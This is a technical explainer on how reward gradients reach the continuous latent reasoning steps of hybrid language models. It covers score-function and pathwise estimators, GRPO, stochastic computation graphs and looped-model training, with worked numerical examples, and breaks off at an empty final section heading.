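# Discrete answers and reward gradients in hybrid latent-reasoning language models

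## How hybrid models answer, and two ways to differentiate a reward

A hybrid latent-reasoning model is a language model that reasons at least partly in continuous vectors (long lists of numbers) and answers in sampled tokens (words or fragments of words). An ordinary reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate working in tokens, before it answers. At each step of the chain, it picks one token from a vocabulary of many thousands. A hybrid model skips that choice for some or all of its working and passes a vector from each step to the next.

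Two complaints about written reasoning motivated the design. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, argued that most tokens in a chain of thought serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, objected that sampling a token commits the model to one line of reasoning even when several look plausible. Vectors also change smoothly as the model's weights change, so one can take derivatives through them. This looks useful for reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model answer questions, score the answers with a numerical reward, and adjust the weights to make high scores more frequent. How useful it is depends on how the model gets from its vectors to the text that is scored.

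### One question from prompt to score

Suppose the prompt is: pens cost £2 for three, so how many pounds do twelve cost? The right answer is 8. The model first replaces each token of the prompt with its embedding, a vector that stands for that token in the model's input. A stack of transformer layers turns the embeddings into hidden states, one for each position. In ordinary generation the last hidden state $h_t$ then passes through an output matrix $W$ and a softmax, a function that turns arbitrary scores into probabilities:

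$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The software running the model draws one token at random according to $p_t$, appends its embedding to the input, and repeats.

Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought), which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a latent mode to this loop. A special marker after the question puts the model into this mode, where it uses the hidden state $h_t$ as the next input embedding and skips the matrix, the softmax and the random draw. Each such pass is a latent step. After some number of latent steps, an end marker returns the model to ordinary generation, and it writes its answer in tokens. To decide when to end latent mode, Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that detects the end point and a fixed count of steps. They mostly used the fixed count because the two methods worked about equally well.

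Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, rebuilt the design on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with up to six latent steps. In their version, the sequence for the pens question would be the prompt, a start marker, six vectors, an end marker, and a short piece of text that ends in "8" or something else. The answer boundary is the point where the model stops passing on vectors and starts sampling the tokens to be scored. Once the prompt and weights are fixed, everything before this boundary is deterministic, and every token after it is sampled.

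Scoring happens last, on the finished text. For mathematics, the scorer is usually a program. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used one that gave 100 points for a correct final answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the requested box, and nothing otherwise. For code, the score can be the share of unit tests that the program passes, an example given in *ARCA* (2026). Other developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores text. None of these scorers receives the six vectors.

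Coconut was trained on worked solutions in ordinary language, not with a reward. Hao and colleagues replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages. At stage $k$, they replaced the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent steps, where $c$ is a fixed setting, and trained the model to assign high probability to the remaining text. There were no correct latent vectors to copy, so the model learned them only through their effect on the later text. Hao and colleagues described the latent vectors as "fully differentiable" and trained the whole system by gradient descent, but the text in that set-up came from a dataset and was not sampled by the model.

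### Hidden states and soft tokens

Feeding back the raw hidden state is one way to make a latent step. The main alternative is the soft token, which keeps the softmax and omits only the draw. The next input is an average of all the token embeddings $e(k)$, each weighted by the probability that the model gives to token $k$:

$$\tilde e_{t+1} = \sum_k p_t[k]\, e(k)$$

If the model puts 70% probability on "4" and 30% on "12" at some point in the pens problem, the soft token is 0.7 times the embedding of "4" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "12".

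Zhang and colleagues preferred weighted averages of embeddings to raw hidden states because hidden states are poorly suited as inputs to larger models. Models below about 7 billion parameters, they write, typically use the same matrix for input embeddings and output scores, so a hidden state is a tolerable input. Larger models typically use separate matrices, so a raw hidden state lies in a different space from the inputs the model was trained on, while a weighted average of embeddings stays in the input space. They could therefore apply soft tokens to existing models of 32 and 70 billion parameters without training, and they report gains of up to 2.48 percentage points in average accuracy. Their models left the thinking phase when the end-of-thinking marker became the most probable token, or when the model had been very confident for several steps in a row, and then sampled the answer in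 the usual way.

Those gains are contested. Butt and colleagues cite a re-examination in which plain soft thinking often did worse than ordinary token-by-token reasoning, apparently because the models relied on the single most probable token and ignored the rest of the mixture. Whether or not soft tokens improve answers, one can differentiate through them. Butt and colleagues point out that, without added noise, the whole chain of soft tokens is a deterministic and differentiable function of the prompt. However, implementations often discard the improbable tokens before averaging and rescale the remaining probabilities, a step that *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) recommends to reduce noise and computation. The average then varies smoothly only as long as the same tokens stay in the mixture, and it can jump when one replaces another.

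### The expected reward and the score-function estimator

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer text and $R(y)$ for its reward. Because the model samples $y$, the quantity to maximise is an average over the answers it might give:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer, the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a hybrid model, the latent steps help determine those probabilities. Real training also averages over many prompts, but one is enough to see the structure.

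Suppose the model answers "8" with probability 0.6 and "6" with probability 0.4, and that the right answer, "8", earns a reward of 1 while "6" earns 0. Then the expected reward is $J = 0.6$. A tiny change in the weights might raise $J$ to 0.601 by making "8" slightly more likely, even though the reward for each answer stays the same. So $J$ has a useful gradient, but it is hard to estimate. A realistic question has too many possible answers to list, so the gradient must be estimated from samples.

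Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, survey the available methods, and two of them matter for hybrid models. The score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, starts from the sum above. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $J$ is the sum of $R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all answers. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting that turns the sum back into an average over samples:

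$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

In practice, one samples an answer, scores it, and raises its log-probability in proportion to the score. This requires being able to sample answers and to differentiate their log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small change in the weights also must not make an impossible answer possible, which a softmax guarantees by giving every token nonzero probability. $R$ only has to return a number for each sampled answer, so it can be a unit test or any other black box.

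In the pens example, suppose a single weight $\theta$ controls the model's preference for "8" through the logistic function, so that the true gradient is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The log-probability of "8" has derivative 0.4, and that of "6" has derivative −0.6. Sampling "8" therefore gives an estimate of 0.4, and sampling "6" gives 0 because the reward is 0. The average is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which matches the true gradient, but no single sample gives that value. In a model with billions of weights and answers hundreds of tokens long, this variation between samples becomes the main practical problem with the method.

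### Baselines and GRPO

The standard remedy is a baseline, a reference value $b$ that one subtracts from the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The average does not change, because probabilities sum to one, which makes the expected gradient of the log-probability zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the condition that, once the prompt is fixed, $b$ must be independent of the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. The usual choice is the expected reward for the prompt, which *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as the variance-minimising baseline "under suitable conditions". The expected reward does not minimise the variance in the pens example. There it is 0.6, and using it as the baseline cuts the variance from 0.0384 to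 0.0096, but a baseline of 0.4 removes the variance entirely, since both answers then give an estimate of exactly 0.24.

The expected reward is itself unknown. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, trains a critic to predict it, and the critic is typically about as large as the model in training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. It samples several answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and uses their average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, and in its basic form every token of an answer receives the same resulting value:

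$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If three of four sampled answers are right, each right one gets about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right, each gets zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but at its core it is the score-function estimator with a particular baseline. The group average breaks the independence condition because it includes the reward of the answer being judged, but the effect is small. Han and Hu show that, without the division by the standard deviation, the result differs from that of a leave-one-out average only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$, or 63/64 for a group of 64, which can be folded into the learning rate.

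### The pathwise estimator

The score-function estimator treats the reward as a bare number. Suppose instead that the model could output a quantity directly, without text, by computing a mean $\mu$ and adding random noise, and that its reward fell off smoothly with the distance from 8, say $R(y) = -(y-8)^2$. An output of 6 then earns −4, and the slope of the reward at that point also reveals that the output should rise. A pathwise gradient uses that slope. It rewrites the sample as $y = g(\epsilon; \theta)$, where $\epsilon$ is noise from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the weights and $g$ is a differentiable function, and it differentiates the reward straight through:

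$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_\theta R(g(\epsilon; \theta))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\nabla_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta g(\epsilon; \theta)\big]$$

This formula requires the reward to be differentiable with respect to $y$, and $y$ to be differentiable with respect to the weights, but it does not require knowing the probability of $y$. Without noise, it reduces to the ordinary chain rule, which is what backpropagation computes.

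The extra information can greatly reduce variance. With a mean of 6 and noise of standard deviation 1, both estimators average to the correct gradient of 4 with respect to the mean. The variance of a single pathwise sample is 4, and that of a single score-function sample is 87, or 42 with the expected reward as baseline. Mohamed and colleagues found the same ordering in their tests on quadratic functions. They warn that the pathwise estimate can become the noisier of the two when the function has sharp peaks or oscillates quickly, because its slope at a sampled point can be misleading. The variance of a pathwise estimate depends on how steep the reward can get and has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of parameters.

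Each part of a hybrid model seems to suit a different gradient estimator. The answer tokens have log-probabilities, which are all the score-function method needs from them. The latent steps have none, so Özeren and Assenmacher had to leave them out of the loss when they applied GRPO to their Coconut-style model. But the latent steps do have a differentiable path back to the weights, whereas in an ordinary reasoning model random sampling interrupts that path at every reasoning token. Does the reward's own derivative reach the reasoning if it is continuous?

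## What a sampled answer blocks and what it leaves open

When the model samples its answer and the scorer receives only the text, the reward's derivative stops at the sampled tokens and does not reach the latent steps. The derivative of the answer's log-probability still reaches them, with the reward serving only as a scaling factor.

### The stochastic computation graph theorem

In *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) worked out which derivatives are needed when a computation mixes ordinary functions with random draws. They represent the computation as a graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it directly. Inputs, such as a model's weights, have no incoming arrows. A deterministic node is a function of the nodes that point to it, and a stochastic node is a random draw whose distribution depends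 on them. Some deterministic nodes are costs, and the goal is the gradient of the expected total cost. The result also applies to rewards, which are costs with the sign flipped.

What matters is whether a path through the graph crosses a random draw. The weights $\theta$ influence a node if any path of arrows leads from them to it. They deterministically influence the node if at least one such path has only deterministic nodes between its two ends. The node at the far end may itself be random. Theorem 1 then gives the gradient as an average of two sums:

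$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c c\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{w} \hat Q_w\, \nabla_\theta \log p(w \mid \cdot) + \sum_{c'} \nabla_\theta\, c'\Big]$$

The sum over $w$ is the score-function estimator, and it covers the random draws that $\theta$ deterministically influences. Each draw contributes the gradient of its log-probability multiplied by $\hat Q_w$, the total sampled cost downstream of that draw, which is treated as a constant. The sum over $c'$ is the pathwise estimator, and it covers the costs that $\theta$ deterministically influences. Each cost contributes its ordinary derivative. The graph's structure determines which estimators a problem requires.

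The theorem requires derivatives only along deterministic paths from $\theta$ to a random draw, including the derivative of that draw's probability. Functions after those draws may be discontinuous or unknown, which is why, as Schulman and colleagues remark, policy gradients work with discontinuous reward functions. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem in a form closer to what software does. It defines the gradient of every sampling operation as zero, so the chain rule drops the blocked paths.

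### The mixed estimator

In a hybrid model without noise in its latent steps, the weights $\theta$ and the prompt $x$ determine the latent vectors, written together as $z(\theta)$. The weights, the prompt and $z$ determine the probabilities of the possible answers. The model draws an answer $y$, and the scorer computes $R(y)$.

Two kinds of path lead from $\theta$ to $y$. One runs through the latent vectors, and the other is direct, since the same weights also process the answer tokens. Neither crosses a random draw before reaching $y$. But every path to $R(y)$ passes through $y$. The weights therefore deterministically influence the answer and not the reward, which leaves the sum over costs empty:

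$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta))\big]$$

One can check this without the theorem by differentiating the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta))\, R(y)$. The product rule gives each answer one term from the change in its probability and one from the change in its reward. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) write out both terms in *DiCE* and note that people often ignore the reward's term because the reward usually depends only on the sample. That is true here, since the text "8" earns the same score whatever the weights are, so the reward's term is zero. This leaves $\sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta))$, which the logarithm identity from the previous section turns into the formula above.

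The gradient in that formula is a total derivative, so it splits in two:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta)) = \partial_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big|_{z\ \text{fixed}} + \Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_z \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The part with $z$ fixed changes how the answer head, meaning here everything the model computes after the answer boundary, turns given vectors into text. The part with $\partial z / \partial \theta$ changes the vectors in the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. Multiplying both parts by the reward gives the mixed estimator, which uses the score-function estimator at the answer and ordinary backpropagation through the latent steps before it. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) already included results on how to integrate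 REINFORCE algorithms with backpropagation.

In code, one minimises $-R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z(\theta))$ with the reward detached, but the latent vectors must stay attached. If the software detaches them as well, the estimate loses the term with $\partial z / \partial \theta$ and no longer averages to the gradient of $J$. Foerster and colleagues show that differentiating this surrogate loss twice can give a wrong second derivative.

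A real answer has several tokens, each sampled separately. Suppose the model writes "£" and then "8". The transformer attends to the positions of the latent vectors when it computes the probability of "8", so backpropagation can reach the vectors through that computation, treating the sampled "£" as fixed. The latent vectors also affect "8" indirectly, because different vectors might have led to a different first token. Backpropagation can't follow this second route, which passes through the sampling of "£". Nothing is missing from the gradient, though, because the log-probability of "£" has its own term in the sum, multiplied by the same reward.

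None of these terms contains a derivative of $R$. Suppose one scorer is a string match and the other is a large neural network, smooth in all its inputs, and both give 1 to "8" and 0 to "6". Every sampled update is then identical, and a table of answers and scores would give the same updates. The network's smoothness makes no difference because the estimator uses only its output.

### When the reward depends on the weights directly

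The reward's term in the gradient vanishes only if the scorer does not contain the weights being trained. *REAL* (2026), a method for training language models as judges, states this assumption explicitly. Some recent designs deliberately violate it. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers rewards such as the log-probability that the model assigns to a known correct answer after a sampled chain of thought. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) uses, among other options, the average probability of the correct answer's tokens. In both cases the trainer supplies the answer instead of the model sampling it, so the reward also depends on the weights through a path that involves no sampling, and this adds a direct term to the gradient.

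Leaving out that term can reverse the gradient's sign. In a toy example from Foerster and colleagues, a variable is 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and the objective is $1-\theta$ in the first case and $1+\theta$ in the second. The true gradient is $1 - 4\theta$, but the score-function term alone gives $-2\theta$. At $\theta = 0.1$ these are 0.6 and −0.2, so an optimiser using only the score-function term would move $\theta$ in the wrong direction.

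Penalties on the model's own probabilities, such as GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy, also depend directly on the weights and can contribute pathwise terms. Those terms are derivatives of the penalty, so they carry no information about how a unit test or an answer checker would score a different answer.

### A two-answer example

Suppose the model answering the pens question now has one weight, $\theta$, one latent number, $z = 2\theta$, and two possible answers. It answers "8" with probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic function, and "6" otherwise. Let $\sigma(z) = 0.2$, so $z$ is about −1.39 and $\theta$ is about −0.69. The right answer, "8", earns a reward of 1, and "6" earns 0.

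The expected reward is $J = \sigma(2\theta) = 0.2$. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, so the true gradient is $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. A trainer who samples one answer will get one of these estimates:

| Sampled answer | Probability | $\partial \log \pi / \partial z$ | $dz/d\theta$ | Estimate without baseline | Estimate with baseline 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
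| "8" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
| "6" | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 |

The estimates average 0.32 with or without the baseline, but the baseline lowers their variance from 0.41 to 0.23. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient would take 400 sampled answers without the baseline and 225 with it.

The derivative of the latent number, $dz/d\theta = 2$, is exact in every sample. All the randomness is in the outer factor $(R - b)\, \partial \log \pi / \partial z$, which is 0.8 or 0 without the baseline and 0.64 or 0.04 with it. Backpropagation through the latent step therefore adds no sampling error, but it multiplies the error in the outer factor by 2, which quadruples the variance. If the answer head also had a bias $c$, so that the probability of "8" was $\sigma(z + c)$ with $c$ at 0, the same two samples would give gradient estimates for $c$ of 0.8 and 0 without the baseline.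 These estimates have no factor of 2 because the bias does not act through the latent number.

As in the earlier version of this example, the expected reward, here 0.2, is not the best baseline. Schulman and colleagues show that the optimal baseline for a single weight is an average of the reward, with each answer weighted by its probability times the squared gradient of its log-probability. In this example it is 0.8, and both samples then give exactly 0.32. They also show that a baseline may depend on anything the draw does not influence. The latent vectors come before the answer, so a critic can take them as input when computing the baseline.

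The reward of a single sampled answer is a noisy measure of how useful a latent thought was, so *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) fixes the thought and averages the rewards of several answers. In a model with deterministic latent steps, every answer to a prompt already starts from the same latent vectors $z$. The Jacobian $\partial z / \partial \theta$ is therefore the same for all of them, so a trainer can average the signals that arrive at $z$ and backpropagate through the latent steps once.

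### Three different "reward gradients"

Papers on latent reasoning use phrases like "reward gradient" for at least three quantities. The reliable way to tell them apart is to check what the $\nabla$ acts on.

Strictly, the reward gradient is the derivative of $R$ with respect to its own input. It measures how the score would change if the answer changed slightly, so it requires a scorer that accepts continuous input. *∇-Reasoner* (2026), which improves answers by gradient descent while the model is in use, represents each answer token as an adjustable vector over the vocabulary. Its gradient includes a term from differentiating the reward with respect to that vector. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) works with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds. Its reward model is a neural network that is differentiable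 in its input token embeddings, but gradients can't pass back through the sampling step to the language model. The method therefore gives the reward model a continuous stand-in for the sampled tokens, called a relaxation.

More often the phrase refers to $R(y)\, \nabla_z \log \pi(y \mid x, z)$, the gradient of the answer's log-probability weighted by the reward. The mixed estimator sends this gradient into the latent steps. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind and calls its gradients "reward-weighted" and "reward-derived". It keeps the model's weights fixed and, for each question, adjusts a few vectors inserted at a middle layer. Every later token attends to those vectors, so every token's log-probability contributes to their gradient. In LatentSeek, the earlier method from *Seek in the Dark* (2025), each latent vector decodes into one token and receives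 a gradient only from that token's log-probability. Despite this difference, neither method differentiates the reward.

The experiments of Yu and colleagues also indicate how much the reward weighting contributes. Across three models and three benchmarks, accuracy averaged 55.9% for ordinary chain of thought and 64.0% for the full method. When they replaced the gradient with random directions, the average was still 60.6%, about the same as LatentSeek with its gradient. More than half of the improvement therefore came from inserting vectors and moving them in random directions.

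*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) words this even more loosely. It studies looped language models, which run each position through the same layers several times before producing a token, and describes the reward signal as back-propagating through the final loop. The corresponding formula multiplies a reward by a log-probability, and the paper proposes using a weighted sum of log-probabilities from all the loops instead.

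The remaining quantity appears when a trainer adds noise to the latent vectors. Butt and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each soft token, so that the model feeds back $\tilde z = z + \text{noise}$. The noisy vector is a random draw with a known density, and up to a constant its log-density is

$$\log p(\tilde z \mid z) = -\frac{\lVert \tilde z - z \rVert^2}{2 s^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Their loss multiplies the reward by the sum of this log-density over all latent steps plus the log-probability of the answer. After a well-rewarded answer, the log-density part pulls the noiseless vector towards the noisy one that the model happened to use. In the terms of the theorem, the noisy vector is now a stochastic node. It blocks the path from earlier computation to the answer, just as a sampled token would, and the log-density takes over the work of the blocked path.

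The same noisy model can also be written as a second graph, in which the noise is an outside input and the noisy latent vector is a deterministic function of the weights and the noise. Gradients can then flow again from the answer's log-probability back through the vector. Both graphs give gradients that are correct on average. The gradient contains the noise log-density when the latent vector is sampled, and $\nabla_z \log \pi$ when the vector is a deterministic function. The answer is sampled in both graphs, so neither gradient includes the derivative of the reward.

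*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these pieces in one formula. The method runs each latent step several times with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and fits a Gaussian to the results. Here too, the reward, minus a baseline, serves only as a multiplier on the log-density of the latent vectors under those Gaussians, the log-probability of the answer tokens and the log-probability of stopping where the model stopped.

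### Why differentiable latents do not make the gradient pathwise

Backpropagating the reward to the weights with a pathwise gradient requires the latent vectors to be differentiable in the weights, the answer to be differentiable in the latent vectors, and the reward to be differentiable in the answer. The differentiability of the latent steps, which is the stated reason for using this gradient, satisfies only the first condition.

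The claim about the latent vectors mostly holds. As the previous section described, a noiseless chain of soft tokens is a smooth function of the weights, except for jumps when the implementation discards improbable tokens. Stopping can also cause jumps. If the model stops when some score passes a threshold, a tiny change in the weights can add or remove a whole step. This doesn't happen when the number of latent steps is fixed, as in most of the Coconut experiments.

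The reward is usually not differentiable in the answer, since a checker or a unit test returns one of a few fixed values. People tend to question this premise, and it is the easier obstacle to remove. A neural reward model is differentiable in the embeddings it receives, and one could imagine a task in which the answer controls a simulator whose equations are all smooth.

Neither repair would be enough, because the answer is not differentiable in the latent vectors. The probability of each answer varies smoothly with $z$, but the answer itself is either "8" or "6". One can still write the sample as a function of noise, as a pathwise estimate requires. In the two-answer example, this means drawing a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and answering "8" if $u < \sigma(2\theta)$. This gives the right probabilities, and the distribution of $u$ does not depend on the weight $\theta$. But for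 any fixed $u$, the reward is a step function of $\theta$ with one jump. Its derivative is 0 for almost every draw, so the pathwise estimate averages to 0, while the true gradient is 0.32.

The missing gradient comes entirely from draws whose answer changes. Raising $\theta$ by 0.01 raises the probability of "8" by about 0.0032, so about 0.3% of draws switch from "6" to "8" and gain a full point of reward. The reward for the other draws stays the same. The pathwise estimator averages the slope of the reward across draws, so it misses these jumps. For this reason, Schulman and colleagues require the cost to be continuous in $\theta$ for every value of the noise when using the pathwise estimator. Weber and colleagues note in a footnote that one can always reparametrise a random variable, but not always differentiably.

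The expected reward is a differentiable function of the latent vectors, because it is a sum of smooth probabilities weighted by fixed rewards. This is close to the argument's conclusion. In the example, the exact derivative is $\partial J / \partial z = 0.16$. But computing it requires the reward of every possible answer, or some substitute for that knowledge, and one sampled answer supplies only one of those rewards.

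In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that the distinction matters less than it seems. They prove that if an action is a mean plus noise of fixed shape, and the reward is differentiable in the action, the score-function and pathwise estimators are equal on average. For ordinary language models, they find that backpropagation that treats sampled tokens as fixed misses one route at each step, from a hidden state through the sampled token to the next hidden state. The route through attention stays open. They bound the size of the missing route by a quantity that shrinks as the model becomes more certain of its next token.

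The part about attention also applies to hybrid models, where it explains how a gradient from a late answer token can reach an early latent step. The bound compares an ordinary model with a continuous relaxation of that model. It does not measure error in the score-function gradient, which is correct on average however uncertain the model is. Certainty does not help learning. In the two-answer example, the gradient is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "8", so it falls from 0.32 at $p = 0.2$ to about 0.02 at $p = 0.01$ as the model becomes more certain of the other answer.

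Asadulaev and colleagues used checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, on a task of copying one of four labels. They set the reward equal to the probability of the correct label so that the reward would be differentiable and they could measure exact gradients. They describe the set-up as "partially toy-like". This reward does not depend on a sampled answer, so their experiments do not test the case of a scored text either.

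A reward can still train deterministic latent steps when the answer is sampled. Theorem 1 requires log-probabilities only for random draws, such as the answer. For deterministic nodes it requires derivatives, which the latent steps have. Butt et al. write that noiseless soft thinking is "not amenable to direct RL training via Reinforce-like algorithms" because its reasoning involves no random choices. You et al. likewise treat the lack of a log-probability for each latent step as a barrier to learning from outcomes. But this lack only prevents us from treating latent steps as actions and reinforcing them the way we reinforce tokens.

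Noiseless latent steps don't vary between samples, so if the model samples 64 answers to the pens question, all 64 follow from the same latent vectors. Their rewards can show which answers to favour given those vectors and, through $\nabla_z \log \pi$, which way to nudge the vectors, but not whether a quite different chain of vectors would have done better.

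## Sending the answer's learning signal back through the latent steps

Training a hybrid model with the mixed estimator requires an ordinary GRPO loop and latent vectors that stay attached to the computation graph during the update. Several published methods use this loop but detach the vectors, and their descriptions do not always make this clear.

### The training loop

For the pens question, with $n$ latent steps and $G$ sampled answers, one update runs as follows:

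1. Compute the latent vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ one after another, with the software recording every operation.
2. Sample $G$ answers that all start from those vectors, score them, and turn the scores into advantages $\hat A_i$ by comparing each with the group average.
3. Compute the log-probability of each answer and form the loss $L = -\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, z_{1:n})$, with the advantages detached.
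4. Backpropagate $L$ through the answer tokens. This gives one part of the gradient for the weights, and a gradient $g_t$ at each latent vector, with the other vectors held fixed.
5. Work back from $z_n$ to $z_1$. At each step, add the signal arriving from later latent vectors, then pass the total on to the weights and to the earlier vectors.

The last step follows a recursion:

$$\delta_t = g_t + \sum_{s > t} \Big(\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial z_t}\Big)^{\!\top} \delta_s, \qquad \nabla_\theta L = \partial_\theta L\big|_{z\ \text{fixed}} + \sum_t \Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \delta_t$$

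Each derivative on the right measures only the direct effect of one quantity on another, with the vectors in between held fixed. Automatic differentiation does steps 4 and 5 in a single call.

GRPO often makes more than one update from the same batch of answers. It then replaces the log-probability with the ratio of the answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones, and clips that ratio to limit each update. The new weights also produce new latent vectors, so the trainer must rerun the latent steps before each update. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) randomly switches off parts of the network during each run and stores the random seed. During the update, it reuses the seed to rerun the latent steps with the current weights and the same parts switched off. The learning signal can then reach the latent steps, as long as the software records the second run.

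### Time, memory and the size of the gradient

Once an ordinary reasoning model has written its chain of thought, the trainer has every token and can compute all the log-probabilities in one parallel pass. Latent steps don't allow this, because each step's input is the previous step's output. Six latent steps require six sequential passes before the pass that scores the answer. In a model with 30 layers, the longest path from the answer back to the prompt therefore crosses 210 layers instead of 30. However, the whole group of answers can share one latent chain, as described in the previous section.

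Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of latent steps. An ordinary pass over the same number of tokens stores roughly as much, so the latent steps add more to training time than to memory use. If memory is short, a trainer can discard some intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which takes more time.

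A long chain can also shrink or enlarge the gradient. Suppose there are six latent vectors, each a single number, and changing one by one unit changes the next by $a$ units. If the answer depended only on the sixth vector, the signal reaching the first would be multiplied by $a^5$, which is 0.03 for $a = 0.5$ and 7.6 for $a = 1.5$. But in a transformer, the answer tokens can attend to all six vectors directly. If each direct link contributes a signal of 1, the total at the first vector is 1.97 for $a = 0.5$ and 20.8 for $a = 1.5$. Direct attention therefore keeps the gradient at early latent steps from vanishing, but it can still explode. The usual safeguard is to clip the gradient's overall length, which also shrinks the part that trains the answer head.

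### Rewarding every loop of a looped model

Looped models have a similar chain inside every token. Ouro, the model used in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, ran each position through the same layers four times in these experiments. One can apply the output matrix and softmax after any loop $t$ to get a provisional next-token distribution $P^{(t)}$, but the model samples only from the last one. GRPO accordingly uses $\log P^{(4)}$ of each sampled token. The paper's method, RLTT (Reward Latent Thought Trajectories), replaces it with a weighted sum over the loops:

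$$\hat A \sum_{t=1}^{4} \omega_t\, \nabla_\theta \log P^{(t)}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}), \qquad \sum_t \omega_t = 1$$

In the main experiments, $\omega_t$ was the probability that Ouro's built-in stopping mechanism gave to stopping at loop $t$.

Because the loops are deterministic, backpropagation already carries GRPO's signal from the last loop to the earlier ones, although RLTT's stated motivation is that GRPO assigns credit only to the final latent state. RLTT adds shorter routes for this signal, which changes the objective. The tokens are sampled from $P^{(4)}$, so $\log P^{(2)}$ is not their log-probability under the distribution that produced them, and the weighted sum no longer estimates the gradient of the expected reward. Subtracting a baseline also now changes the expected gradient. If the last loop gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.3, the expected gradient of the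 second loop's log-probability with respect to its own score for "8" is $0.6 \times 0.7 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. It would be zero if the tokens were sampled from the second loop's own distribution. RLTT is best understood as GRPO plus an extra training signal that pushes early loops to predict the tokens of above-average responses.

This extra signal seems to work well. The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro averaged 38.8% on five mathematics benchmarks before training on mathematics problems, 42.5% after training with GRPO, and 51.2% after training with RLTT. RLTT also did better than GRPO with fewer loops. With two loops, it scored 81.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 66.2% for GRPO. The choice of weights made little difference, as three schemes scored between 85.0% and 86.8% on MATH-500 with all four loops.

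Part of RLTT's advantage over GRPO comes from its shorter responses. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, RLTT scored 78.4% on MATH-500 and GRPO 42.4%, presumably because many GRPO responses were cut off. With 4,096 tokens, twice the limit used in training, the gap shrank from 36 points to 9. The paper's significance tests account for variation across sampled answers, but not across training runs.

RLTT had to store log-probabilities for every loop, which halved the number of tokens that fitted on each processor. Total training time still fell by 10% because the responses were shorter. The method cannot be applied directly to Coconut-style latent steps, because it scores the early predictions at each position against a sampled token, and a latent step before the answer boundary has no such token.

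### One latent chain for the whole group

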